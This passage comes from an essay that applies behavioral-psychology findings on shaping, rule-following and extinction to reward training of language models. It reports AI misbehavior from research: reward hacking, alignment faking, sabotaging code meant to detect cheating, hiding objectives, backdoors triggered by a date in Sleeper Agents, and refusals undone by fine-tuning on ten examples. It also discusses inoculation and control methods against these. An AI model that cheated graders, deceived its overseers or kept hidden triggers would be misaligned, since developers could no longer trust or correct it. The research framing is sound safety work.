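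The result is less reassuring when errors are systematic. If a grader always accepts a particular wrong answer, that answer gets at least as much reward as a right one, however accurate the grader is on average.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The standard protection against drift in language models is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the form given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the developer maximizes

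$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the expected reward minus a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two give every response the same probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the policy that maximizes an objective of this form:

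$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response starts from its probability in the reference model, and the reward then multiplies it.

Suppose two wordings have probabilities of 80% and 20% in the reference model and both earn a reward of 1. Without the penalty, every mixture of them has an expected reward of 1, so a split of 99 and 1 does as well as 80 and 20, and the ratio can change during training. With the penalty, the exponential multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the general result that responses with equal rewards keep their proportions from the reference model. This holds for any positive $\beta$ if training reaches the optimum.

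Now suppose a slight, unintended bias in the grader adds 0.1 to the reward for the rarer wording. The optimum then depends heavily on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Common wording | Rare wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.04 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The penalty thus works well against aimless drift but much less well against a biased grader. It also applies equally to good and bad habits, so if the 80% wording contains needless flattery, the penalty will help preserve it.

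Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the newly trained one, which weakens the penalty over time. If every round reaches its optimum, ten rounds with $\beta = 1$ produce the same model as one round with $\beta = 0.1$, so the rare wording ends up at 40% instead of 22%.

### What the penalty cannot prevent

The KL penalty is much larger for adopting a rare response than for dropping a common one. Dropping the wording that the reference model uses 20% of the time gives a divergence of only 0.22, whereas always giving a response that the reference model produces once in a million times gives 13.8. *ARMOR* (2026) cites this asymmetry to explain why models trained with a KL penalty can collapse onto a few shortcuts. If the reference model already uses a shortcut, relying on it entirely adds little penalty, even if the model stops using other valid methods. Raising $\beta$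 enough to prevent this also penalizes useful changes.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that the penalty prevents collapse because every response the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This is true at the optimum, but that probability could be only 0.02%, and a developer who samples a few hundred answers would probably never see a response that rare.

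Real models may also be unable to reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why this favors collapse when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the best varied policy the network can learn gets 95% of answers right, while a repetitive one gets 97% right but has a divergence 0.5 higher. The repetitive policy gains 0.02 in reward and loses $0.5\beta$ in penalty, so it scores higher overall whenever $\beta$ is below 0.04. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward a single outcome, and that the penalty only counteracts it.

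Zhao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. With $\beta$ at 0.001, one model wrote almost only TinyGSM code by the end of training. At 0.01, it still wrote TinyGSM code most often but also wrote some solutions in ordinary language, and its accuracy was about the same.

Rare but enormous grading errors are another weakness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers rewards whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. A model can then raise its average reward without limit by occasionally giving a wildly overrated response, which barely changes the divergence and brings no real improvement. The reward models tested in the paper did not seem to have such errors, and limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 rules them out.

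### Narrowing or widening the response on purpose

Animal trainers have no reference copy of the animal to compare with. They deal with unwanted variation mainly by defining the response more tightly, as Benavides and colleagues did when they rewarded only responses on the middle lever. This method carries over to language models. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded a model for reasoning in one language. A grader of clarifying questions could require a single question, in the user's language, that names the missing information. But a new requirement may also rule out useful forms of the behavior.

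A trainer who wants varied behavior has to make the reward depend on variety. Page and Neuringer (1985) gave pigeons food for a sequence of eight pecks on two keys only if it differed from their recent sequences. The birds' sequences became more varied as the number of previous sequences each new one had to differ from rose from 5 to 25, then slightly less varied at 50. When the birds got food equally often regardless of what they pecked, their sequences varied less.

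Page and Neuringer concluded that reward can strengthen variability itself. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, doubt this, partly because variability doesn't respond to training conditions as other behavior does. For example, delaying food usually weakens its effect, but it hardly changes how much animals vary when varying earns them food. Nergaard and Holth suggest that each sequence gains strength when it is rare enough to earn food and loses strength when the bird has just used it. This would keep the bird varying its sequences even if reward doesn't strengthen variability itself.

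*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes training models in the same way, by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. If a model produces one correct wording 40% of the time and another 10% of the time, a reward of 1 becomes 2.5 for the common wording and 10 for the rare one. The common wording appears four times as often, so both earn the same total reward on average, and in theory they become equally likely. The method would need an accurate grader, because it would also greatly magnify the reward for a rare response that the grader accepts by mistake. Rewarding variation has not been tested as a way to keep a trait such as honesty from narrowing to a few stock phrases.

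The usual remedy for observer drift is to retrain observers against a fixed set of scored examples and check them at unannounced times. Human graders of language models presumably need the same treatment. Freezing a model grader keeps its standard from slowly changing, but the developer still has to collect the trained model's newest responses and correct the grader where it has begun to fail.

The checks should start early. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the most important part of the change in a model's weights follows a nearly straight line during reward training. They predicted its later state from early checkpoints with an average error below 5%. They used these predictions to speed up training on reasoning tasks, but a developer could try the same extrapolation on answer length or language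 and stop a run before the drift becomes obvious.

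## Instructions and self-reports as carriers of a behavior

In what Stokes and Baer called mediated generalization, the trainer teaches a response, usually a verbal one, that the learner can produce anywhere and that then cues the behavior. For example, a child who learns to say "I'm going to share" before sharing can also say it at home, where it may prompt sharing. Words are easier to bring into a new setting than physical cues such as the table and chairs that Rincover and Koegel had to bring outdoors.

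This works only if what the learner says affects what the learner does. In young children it often doesn't, so trainers have to teach the connection.

### Saying and doing

In *Developing Correspondence Between the Non‐Verbal and Verbal Behavior of Preschool Children*, Risley and Hart (1968) worked with two groups of six children. At first, a child got a snack at the end of the day for reporting that they had used a particular material during free play, whether or not this was true. The snacks had little or no effect on what the children played with. Risley and Hart then gave the snack only for true reports, so a child had to both use the material and say so.

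In one group, all the children began to use the material. Risley and Hart repeated the two steps with a series of other materials. Eventually the first step, giving the children a snack just for saying they had used a material, was enough to make them use it more. The children made the claim at the end of one day and played at least 22 hours later, so their words were affecting what they did the next day.

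The children in the second group became accurate by claiming less often to have used the material. This was less useful, because they still used it only now and then. Later steps suggested that children have to keep making the claim for the play to follow. A child who made no claim, even by honestly saying "no", gave the adult nothing to reward.

The order of saying and doing also matters. In *Developing Correspondence between Children's Words and Deeds*, Israel and O'Leary (1973) had some preschoolers say what they would do and then do it, while others acted first and reported afterward. Rewarding only what the children said did not increase both saying and doing. Rewarding saying and doing together worked better when the children spoke first. Acting first produced high agreement between words and actions only in children who had already trained in the say-then-do order. One likely reason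 is that a promise can prompt the act it describes, whereas a report can only influence later acts.

A promise may work no better than an instruction from someone else. Henninger McMahon (2021) reviews experiments in which preschoolers played with a chosen toy about as often when an adult told them to as when they announced it themselves, and less often when nobody said anything. But Ward and Stare (1990) found some advantages to having the child speak. Five of the six children who made promises also kept their word about a toy that had not been part of training, compared with two of the six who had only followed instructions. When the researchers went back to rewarding only statements, play stayed above its original level for a while in five of the children who had made promises and one of those who had followed instructions. With only six children in each group, these differences need replication.

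A child's statement about what they will do could carry a behavior into every setting only if the child had learned to do what they say in general. Luciano, Herruzo and Barnes-Holmes (2001), in *Generalization of Say-Do Correspondence*, trained 11 preschoolers to touch whichever of three figures they had said they would touch. Before training, the children could tell that an adult who promised to close their eyes but touched their nose had not done what they said, yet they did not keep to their own statements. After training, the researchers tested them on new promises, such as which shelf they would put a pencil on or which colored door they would go to. The children were more likely to do what they said on the first attempt at each new task if they had practiced stating their choice with a symbol on paper instead of aloud. The researchers thought the symbol helped the statement keep its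 influence in the room where the child acted.

There is little evidence that correspondence training produces general promise-keeping. Henninger McMahon found 220 experimental evaluations of the training and judged only 43 to be high quality, and few studies had reported that the skill spread. Lloyd (2002), in *A review of correspondence training*, notes that early training did not always help people keep new promises and that researchers almost abandoned the topic after 1992.

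### When people follow a rule after it stops working

Adults can learn a behavior by hearing what earns the reward. Behavior analysts call the result rule-governed behavior, as opposed to behavior shaped by its consequences. People usually learn faster with a rule, especially when the contingency is complicated, but they may be slower to notice when the contingency changes.

*Uninstructed Human Responding* (Shimoff, Catania and Matthews, 1981) compared shaped behavior with instructed behavior. College students pressed a telegraph key that occasionally turned on a light, and while it was on they could earn points worth money. At first, they had to press slowly. The researchers taught some students to do this by shaping and others by demonstration and written instructions, then dropped the requirement.

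For some students, each press now had a certain chance of turning on the light, so pressing faster earned more. Students who had learned by shaping usually sped up, but those who had learned from instructions usually kept pressing slowly, even when they had encountered the new contingency.

People who can state the right rule don't always follow it. In *Instructional Influence on Human Performance*, Shimoff and Matthews had people write down their guesses about how to earn points. People usually guessed accurately before their pressing became well adapted, but their pressing often stayed poorly adapted even after they had guessed right.

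How people come to state a rule seems to affect whether they follow it. In a 1982 experiment, Catania, Matthews and Shimoff gave some students points for written guesses that came closer and closer to "press fast" or "press slowly". They told other students what to write. The students whose guesses had been shaped tended to press as they had written, even when the schedule of points would normally produce the opposite speed. The students who were told what to write often pressed at a different speed from the one they wrote. A trainer who wants a learner's words to guide behavior therefore can't assume that having the learner recite a rule will be enough.

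Behavior can also look as though consequences shaped it when the learner is following a rule. Shimoff, Matthews and Catania (1986), in *Human Operant Performance*, found that students, like pigeons, pressed faster on a button where speed earned more than on one where it hardly mattered. Then the researchers made speed unimportant on both buttons, and two students slowed down on both. But if the first few presses in a period earned nothing, these students pressed fast for that period. Only changing the contingency revealed that they may have been using a rule like "if presses don't earn anything right away, press fast".

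Experience with several rules can make people more flexible. Baumann, Abreu-Rodrigues and da Silva Souza (2009), in *Rules and Self-Rules*, had students move a square down a pyramid on a screen under either one kind of schedule or three. When the schedule changed, students who had learned several rules adjusted more than those who had learned one, and students without rules were in between. The advantage disappeared when all the training schedules produced similarly fast pressing, so having several rules seems to help only if they lead to different behavior.

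### Asking for the behavior you don't want

Instructions can also limit what a language model learns from reward. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks with a grader that sometimes accepts cheating. If the developer can't fix the grader, they can add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits cheating, then remove the instruction before deployment. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. It aims to make cheating depend on the instruction, so that the model cheats less without it.

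Teams led by Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers described the method in October 2025 in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment by Tan's team, all the training responses were in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained on them with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English when the researchers removed the instruction. Tan's team also used the method to reduce emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on something narrow such as insecure code.

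Wichers and colleagues applied inoculation prompting to cheating on programming tests and flattering the user, among other problems. It reduced the unwanted behavior without much loss of the skill the training was meant to teach. Instructions that more strongly produced the behavior before training worked better as inoculations.

A toy model shows why that might be. Let $p$ be the probability that the model cheats, $g$ its general tendency to cheat and $i$ the effect of the instruction, which is zero when the instruction is absent:

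$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = g + i.$$

Suppose the model cheats 1% of the time without the instruction, which puts $g$ at −4.6, and training continues until it cheats 99% of the time, when the sum is +4.6. Without an instruction during training, $g$ has to rise by 9.2. If an instruction already makes the model cheat 90% of the time, the sum starts at 2.2 and has to rise by only 2.4. If training divides this rise equally between $g$ and $i$, $g$ ends at −3.4, and the model cheats about 3% of the time once the instruction is removed.

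| Cheating with the instruction, before training | Cheating without it, after training |
|---|---|
| No instruction used | 99% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 3% |

This resembles blocking, in which a learner learns little about a new cue when it appears alongside an established one. Tan and colleagues gave a similar explanation, that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

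Both teams mainly trained models to imitate fixed responses. When a model is trained with reward instead, a strong instruction has another drawback, because it makes the model cheat more often in the answers it samples. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt if it cheats successfully in every answer, so it doesn't learn how to solve that problem honestly.

### Inoculation in production training

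MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation during reward training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that could be cheated in those ways. Once the model learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

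Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Changing the instructions during the original training to present cheating as acceptable helped more. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

The toy model doesn't explain this result, since the cheating itself remained. A better explanation is that permission changes what kind of act the cheating is. Cheating without permission is a kind of deception, so rewarding it also strengthens other kinds, while cheating with permission is closer to following an unusual request. Betley and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained a model on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a class.

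Inoculation is thus a kind of discrimination training in which the developer teaches the behavior in the presence of a cue that deployment will lack. Its weakness is therefore that the behavior may return if the cue does.

*Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reported that inoculated models gave few misaligned answers to the usual test questions but misbehaved more when the prompt contained a statement similar in form to the training instruction, even if it had the opposite meaning. Other remedies had the same weakness. A model trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code seemed fine until the researchers asked it to format its answers like Python code, which resembled the training data.

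The problem was smaller, but did not disappear, when the models trained on their own responses or when the training responses included reasoning. That is encouraging for reward-based fine-tuning, which always uses the model's own responses. Still, a developer who uses inoculation should test the model with the original instruction, paraphrases of it, its opposite, and ordinary prompts, because some users will write instructions close to the one used in training.

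Inoculation also requires the developer to anticipate the unwanted behavior, or at least to know which tasks have unreliable graders. A broader version would put one label on all such tasks and train on well-graded tasks without it. The model would need to carry over skills from the labeled tasks, but not bad habits. Wichers and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible for a single known habit, but confirming it for many unknown habits would be harder.

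### Training on principles and reasons

A prompt contains an instruction only if someone puts it there, but a developer can instead train the model to produce the rule itself, which is closer to what Stokes and Baer had in mind. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with its safety policies. A model first answered requests with the relevant policy in its prompt and reasoned about the policy before answering. OpenAI kept the good answers, removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. It then trained the model further with rewards from a grader that could see the policy.

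In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research used a similar method to teach models not to withhold or distort information that matters to a task. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, o3's rate of this covert behavior fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced the behavior, so the improvement could be smaller in ordinary use.

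Neither result shows whether the written principles add anything to the examples. Li, Price and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training models on documents that explained a set of values, then fine-tuning them on examples of behavior. In one experiment, the examples only expressed a liking for certain cheeses. When the documents attributed this taste to pro-American values, the model became more pro-American in general. When they attributed it to a concern for affordability, the same examples made the model favor affordability.

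A written reason can determine how a model generalizes from examples that fit several reasons equally well. In tests where a model could act against its developers' wishes, documents about why an AI should not protect itself or its goals from its developers cut the rate of misaligned behavior in Qwen3-32B from 54% to 7%. The rate was 14% with a version of deliberative alignment. Documents that explained the values behind rules led to better generalization than rules alone.

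These models learned by imitating the examples, so we don't yet know whether written reasons shape what models learn from reward as strongly. Written reasons could be a good addition to varied examples, since explaining why ambiguous requests call for questions takes much less effort than collecting ambiguous requests from every domain.

The model may recite the principles without acting on them, like the students who wrote the guesses they were told to write. Rewarding only principled reasoning would repeat the first step of Risley and Hart's experiment, in which children earned snacks for claims that nobody checked. The reward should depend on what the model does. A grader that also scores the reasoning may teach the model to write whatever reasoning scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful for understanding the model's actions.

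### Rewarding honest reports

Developers also train models to describe their own behavior accurately. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 follow each answer with a confession, a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and this score had no effect on the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

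This contingency differs from both of Risley and Hart's. The three compare as follows, depending on whether the learner did what the trainer wanted.

| What happened | Reward for any claim | Reward for true claims | Reward for any honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it and says so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Didn't do it but claims to have | Yes | No | No |
| Didn't do it and admits it | No | No | Yes |

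A learner who earns rewards only for truthfully claiming to have done what the trainer wants has to do it. If any honest report earns the reward, the learner can misbehave and admit it, so the reward doesn't favor better behavior. Joglekar and colleagues deliberately rewarded any honest report, because training would favor hiding faults if admitting them lowered the reward for the answer.

The grader still needs a way to check whether a report is true. Risley and Hart could check the children's reports against their play, but a confession is most valuable when the developer has no other way to find out what the model did. If the grader can't tell a true report from a plausible one, it ends up rewarding claims whether or not they are true.

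Accurate reporting therefore has to generalize from cases that the developer can check to cases that nobody can. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found some evidence in *Spilling the Beans* that it can. They used imitation to train a model to admit simple factual errors when asked, then instructed it to pursue a hidden objective during a longer task and questioned it afterward. It usually admitted the objective, even under pressure to conceal it, whereas the original model lied. However, the objective came from an instruction in the prompt, and a model might find it harder to report a tendency it had acquired through training.

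None of this tests the order that worked best in children, saying something and then doing it. A developer could have a model state at the start of a task that it will not edit the tests, and reward it only if it solves the task and keeps its promise. The developer should require the statement every time, because otherwise the model could avoid breaking promises by not making any, much as the second group of children stopped making claims. One reason to try this is that current models' promises do not reliably control their behavior. Højmark and colleagues' late o3 checkpoint, for example, usually broke its promise when it expected the grader to reward finishing the task.

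### Between pigeons and instructed people

In some respects, language makes models much more like instructed people than like pigeons. Unlike a pigeon, a model can follow a new instruction at once, without any reward for doing so. Permission to cheat can change what else the model learns from cheating, and an explanation can change what it learns from being trained to prefer a cheese.

But the comparison fails when a model responds to an instruction's form instead of its meaning. A person given the opposite of an earlier instruction would not normally do the same thing as before, but Dubiński and colleagues' models sometimes did. In those cases, the instruction worked more like the colored light on a pigeon's key. Developers can't tell from an instruction's wording whether its form or its meaning controls the behavior, so they need to test it.

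Models probably also differ from people in how long they follow a rule after it stops earning reward. The instructed students in Shimoff, Catania and Matthews's study kept pressing slowly even after they had encountered the new contingency. The update rule makes such persistence unlikely in a model that is still training. If an instruction prevents cheating completely, the algorithm never rewards it. But if the model cheats even occasionally and scores higher when it does, each update makes cheating more likely, whatever the instruction.

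This insensitivity would sometimes be useful to a developer, since a model that stayed honest when a faulty grader rewarded cheating would be safer. To test whether written principles provide any of this protection, a researcher could train two copies of a model to the same level of honesty, one with reward alone and the other with principles and reward. The researcher would then train both copies with a grader that favors dishonesty and compare how quickly each changes.

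Mediated generalization applies to language models in a modified form. Written principles and reasons can extend a behavior well beyond its examples, but the developer has to check that they affect what the model does as well as what it writes. Training models to report their actions honestly also shows promise. Using a model's promises to improve its later behavior, as Risley and Hart did with children's claims, is untested.

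## What happens when reward stops

Extinction is the decline of a behavior that no longer produces reward. It happens because animals and people always keep learning after the rewards end. A deployed language model usually doesn't keep learning, so the standard advice on making behavior last needs rethinking for models.

### Extinguished behavior comes back

When a lever stops producing food, a rat eventually stops pressing it, but this extinguished behavior can return without any new reward. According to *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models*, Pavlov was the first to report this. His dogs had stopped salivating at a signal that no longer predicted food, but when one was tested after a delay, it salivated again. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery.

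In people too, behavior that fades after reward stops can partly return with time. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which students clicked a mouse to destroy enemy vehicles in a computer game. The students clicked more than 100 times a minute while clicking worked and fewer than 20 times a minute after it stopped working. Two days later, they clicked more than 40 times a minute, even though clicking still did nothing.

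A change of place can have a similar effect, called renewal. Bouton, Todd and colleagues tested it with 32 rats and two kinds of box in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior* (2011). One kind had striped walls and smelled of pine cleaner, and the other was plain and smelled of lemon. Each rat learned to press a lever for food in one kind of box. Half of the rats then had four half-hour extinction sessions in the other kind, and the rest had them in the box they had trained in. Finally, every rat spent ten minutes in each box, with no food in either.

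Rats that had learned to press in one box and stopped in a second pressed more than ten times as much when they returned to the first. Rats that had learned to press and stopped in the same box pressed 67% more in the other one, where pressing had never been rewarded. All 32 rats pressed more outside the box where extinction had taken place.

The smaller effect is more informative because it shows that leaving the place of extinction was enough to increase pressing. The rat's association of the training box with food might explain why pressing returned there, but it can't explain an increase in a box where pressing had never been rewarded. Bouton and colleagues then tried 12 extinction sessions instead of 4. The rats pressed less overall, but the extra sessions did not measurably weaken renewal.

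Old behavior can also return when its replacement stops working, which behavior analysts call resurgence. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues describe another experiment in which adults pressed a button on a screen over 100 times a minute for points worth money. They stopped pressing it when only a second button paid. When the second button stopped paying too, they went back to pressing the first about 40 times a minute. In Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues' own experiment, with 80 students, a two-day break combined with the loss of the alternative reward brought back more of the old behavior than either did alone.

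Most researchers conclude from such results that extinction suppresses a behavior without erasing it. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* describes extinction as producing a new, context-dependent memory that inhibits the behavior and competes with the original memory. Even details of the original behavior can survive. When Benavides and colleagues returned their rats to the training box, the rats briefly pressed the levers in much the same proportions as before. These results don't rule out some erasure, but much of the original learning clearly remains.

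During extinction, a cue seems to lose its influence on a behavior when the behavior goes unrewarded in the cue's presence, and seeing the cue without a reward isn't enough. *Extinction of cue-evoked drug-seeking relies on degrading hierarchical instrumental expectancies* (Hogarth, Retzler and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments on this. In the first, 33 smokers learned that one key earned cigarettes and another chocolate, and separately that certain letters predicted each prize. Some of the letters were then shown without a prize until about 90% of the smokers expected nothing. Those letters still led the smokers to choose the matching key as strongly as before. In the second, 20 drinkers found that a key for earning beer points never worked while a picture of beer was on the screen. The picture then no longer led them to choose beer, even with a new key.

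### Rewarding a behavior only some of the time

Trainers who expect rewards to end often make them less frequent first. Animals that were rewarded only some of the time usually keep responding longer after rewards stop than animals that were rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Avian Emotions* describes it as occurring in many species and a wide range of conditions. Toads are an exception. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* reports that toads that had always found water at the end of a runway kept running longer after the water was gone than toads that had found it only sometimes.

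A common explanation is that partial reward makes extinction hard to notice. If each of a pigeon's pecks has a one-in-four chance of producing food, about 6% of runs of ten pecks produce none, so the pigeon has probably experienced ten failures in a row before. A pigeon that has received food for every peck can tell at the first failure that something has changed. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a supporting simulation by Redish and colleagues, in which an artificial agent showed the effect when it used the time since its last reward to tell one situation from another.

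John Nevin objected that a trained behavior has to survive more than extinction. It also faces distraction, competing habits and changes in motivation, and frequent reward seems to work better against these. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, compare behavior to a moving body. The rate of responding is its velocity, and its resistance to disruption depends on something like mass. In a 1974 experiment, Nevin's pigeons pecked during two alternating signals, one with 60 food deliveries an hour and the other with 20. When Nevin gave them free food between the signals, pecking fell by a smaller proportion during the signal with more frequent food.

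Nevin and Grace reconcile this with the partial reinforcement effect by distinguishing two things that happen when reward ends. The behavior no longer produces anything, and the situation looks different because the rewards are missing. The second change is greater when rewards were frequent. Their formula is

$$\log\frac{B_x}{B_0} = -\frac{x\,(c + d\,r)}{r^{a}},$$

where $B_0$ is the response rate before extinction, $B_x$ the rate after a time $x$ in extinction, and $r$ the number of rewards per hour during training. The constant $c$ is the effect of breaking the link between behavior and reward, $d$ scales the effect of the changed situation, and $r^a$ is the behavior's mass. From one set of pigeon data, with $c$ set to 1, they estimated $d$ at 0.001 and $a$ at 0.35. The table gives the resulting speed of decline, $(c + dr)/r^a$.

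| Rewards per hour | Disruption, $c + dr$ | Mass, $r^a$ | Speed of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.02 | 2.9 | 0.36 |
| 60 | 1.06 | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 8.8 | 0.17 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 18.2 | 0.27 |

A pigeon that gets food for every peck can earn about 4,000 rewards per hour of pecking time. With these numbers, the formula predicts that its behavior would fade faster than with 500 rewards an hour, but more slowly than with 20. Nevin and Grace fitted four constants to only nine measurements, and note that the formula misses the burst of responding that often occurs at the start of extinction. For disruptions that leave the rewards in place, the term $dr$ drops out, and the formula predicts that more reward always makes behavior more persistent.

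A therapist who rewards a behavior less often to guard against extinction may therefore make it less resistant to every other kind of disruption. Nevin and Grace cite a study in which children earned points for relaxing their muscles in two situations, and in one of them also got extra points or toys regardless of what they did. The children relaxed about equally in both. When all points and feedback stopped, they stayed relaxed longer in the situation where they had gotten the extras.

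Rewards can strengthen unwanted behavior in the same way. Mace (1991) studied a child who stole food. Rewarding the child for eating properly made the thefts less frequent, but when adults then physically blocked the thefts, the child kept trying to steal for much longer than in an earlier phase without the extra rewards.

*Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory's predictions in children with severe destructive behavior. Before treatment, destructive behavior was rewarded, for example with a toy, either often or rarely. The child then learned to ask instead, and finally neither asking nor destructive behavior worked. Resurgence, the return of destructive behavior in this last stage, fell most when that behavior had rarely been rewarded before treatment, either alone or combined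 with a longer treatment and leaner rewards for asking. In one child, destructive behavior returned to 59% of its earlier level without the combined changes and 11% with them. The groups were small, with 21 usable data sets across four strategies.

### Natural consequences and booster training

A trainer can avoid extinction by teaching behavior that everyday life will keep rewarding. Donald Baer and Montrose Wolf (1970) called this arrangement a behavioral trap. A mouse only has to go for the cheese to be caught. Similarly, a child may need help only to start playing with a group, because playing with other children is rewarding in itself.

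Allen and colleagues (1964) worked with a four-year-old who spent most of nursery school alone or with adults. When the teachers began paying attention to the child only during play with other children, such play rose from roughly a tenth of the morning to more than half. The teachers later reduced their special attention, and the child was still playing with others at checks over the following weeks.

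Some behavior is harder to maintain with everyday rewards alone. Arredulfo and colleagues point out that asking for a cookie often produces one, while sharing a cookie means losing it. Researchers who teach such skills often reduce their own rewards gradually before testing whether the skill lasts, or teach parents, teachers and siblings to respond to it. If everyday rewards still aren't enough, the trainer can briefly repeat the original training from time to time, which is called booster training.

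### Why a deployed model does not undergo extinction

Once a model's weights are fixed, giving a million honest answers without reward doesn't change how likely it is to give another. Waiting two days doesn't change that likelihood either, so spontaneous recovery has no counterpart in such a model. A long conversation can change how the model responds, but only because the model has more text to respond to, and the change doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

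Even during training, ending the reward for a behavior weakens it only if another response scores higher, because GRPO changes nothing when every sampled response to a prompt scores the same. In a rat, unrewarded behavior declines even without a better-rewarded alternative.

The penalty for leaving the reference model is an exception. Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest and then continues training it on other tasks. The developer still includes honesty prompts but no longer rewards honesty, and still uses the copy from before honesty training as the reference. The penalty will tend to pull the model back toward its old answers. Using the honest model as the new reference avoids this.

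### How later training undoes a behavior

Training on something else can remove a behavior quickly. GPT-3.5 Turbo normally refused harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on ten examples chosen to undo those refusals, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safety training of the models they tested, though less severely.

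A toy model suggests why so few examples can be enough. Suppose a model responds to a request in the trained way with probability $p$, and otherwise in the opposite way. If later training rewards the opposite response, the model has to produce that response before the algorithm can strengthen it. Under the plain update rule, the log-odds of the trained response then fall at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$. If the model instead imitates written examples of the opposite response, it doesn't have to produce one first, and the rate is proportional to $p$. The table shows how long $p$ takes to fall to 50%, relative to the first row of each column.

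| Trained response at the start | Opposite response rewarded | Opposite response imitated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 8 | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | 76 | 2.6 |

Training a behavior past the point where it looks reliable thus protects it well against later rewards for the opposite, but poorly against imitation. GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows the difference, to about 12 instead of 76 in the last row of the table. The table also shows that models have a counterpart to Nevin's distinction between rate and resistance. A hundred test prompts are barely enough to distinguish a rate of 99% from 99.9%, yet a behavior at 99.9% takes about nine times as long to undo with reward. The toy model leaves out how training on one task affects others through shared weights, which is presumably how harmless data caused damage.

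Behavior that developers have trained away can return easily. Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks until an ability seemed to be gone, then found that a little more training revived it. They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly added a thin "wrapper" around an ability that was still there. Psychologists similarly believe that extinction leaves much of the original learning intact, although the mechanism may be quite different.

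Something like renewal also occurs in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training without the 2024 cue did not reliably remove the hidden behavior. Hogarth and colleagues' experiment with drinkers suggests penalizing the behavior when its cue is present, but a developer who doesn't know the cue can't do this directly.

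Reward-trained models could plausibly show something like resurgence too. When the algorithm penalizes a response, the other responses gain probability, and those that were already more likely gain the most. If a model has learned to give partial help instead of flat refusals, and later training penalizes partial help, flat refusals may come back because they are the next most likely response. A developer could avoid this by rewarding a specific better response at the same time.

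Developers can adapt booster training by mixing some of the original training prompts into every later stage, rather than waiting for the behavior to fade. Qi and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data reduced the damage but did not fully prevent it. Their experiments used older models, so the amounts of data needed may be different today.

### OpenAI's persistence tests

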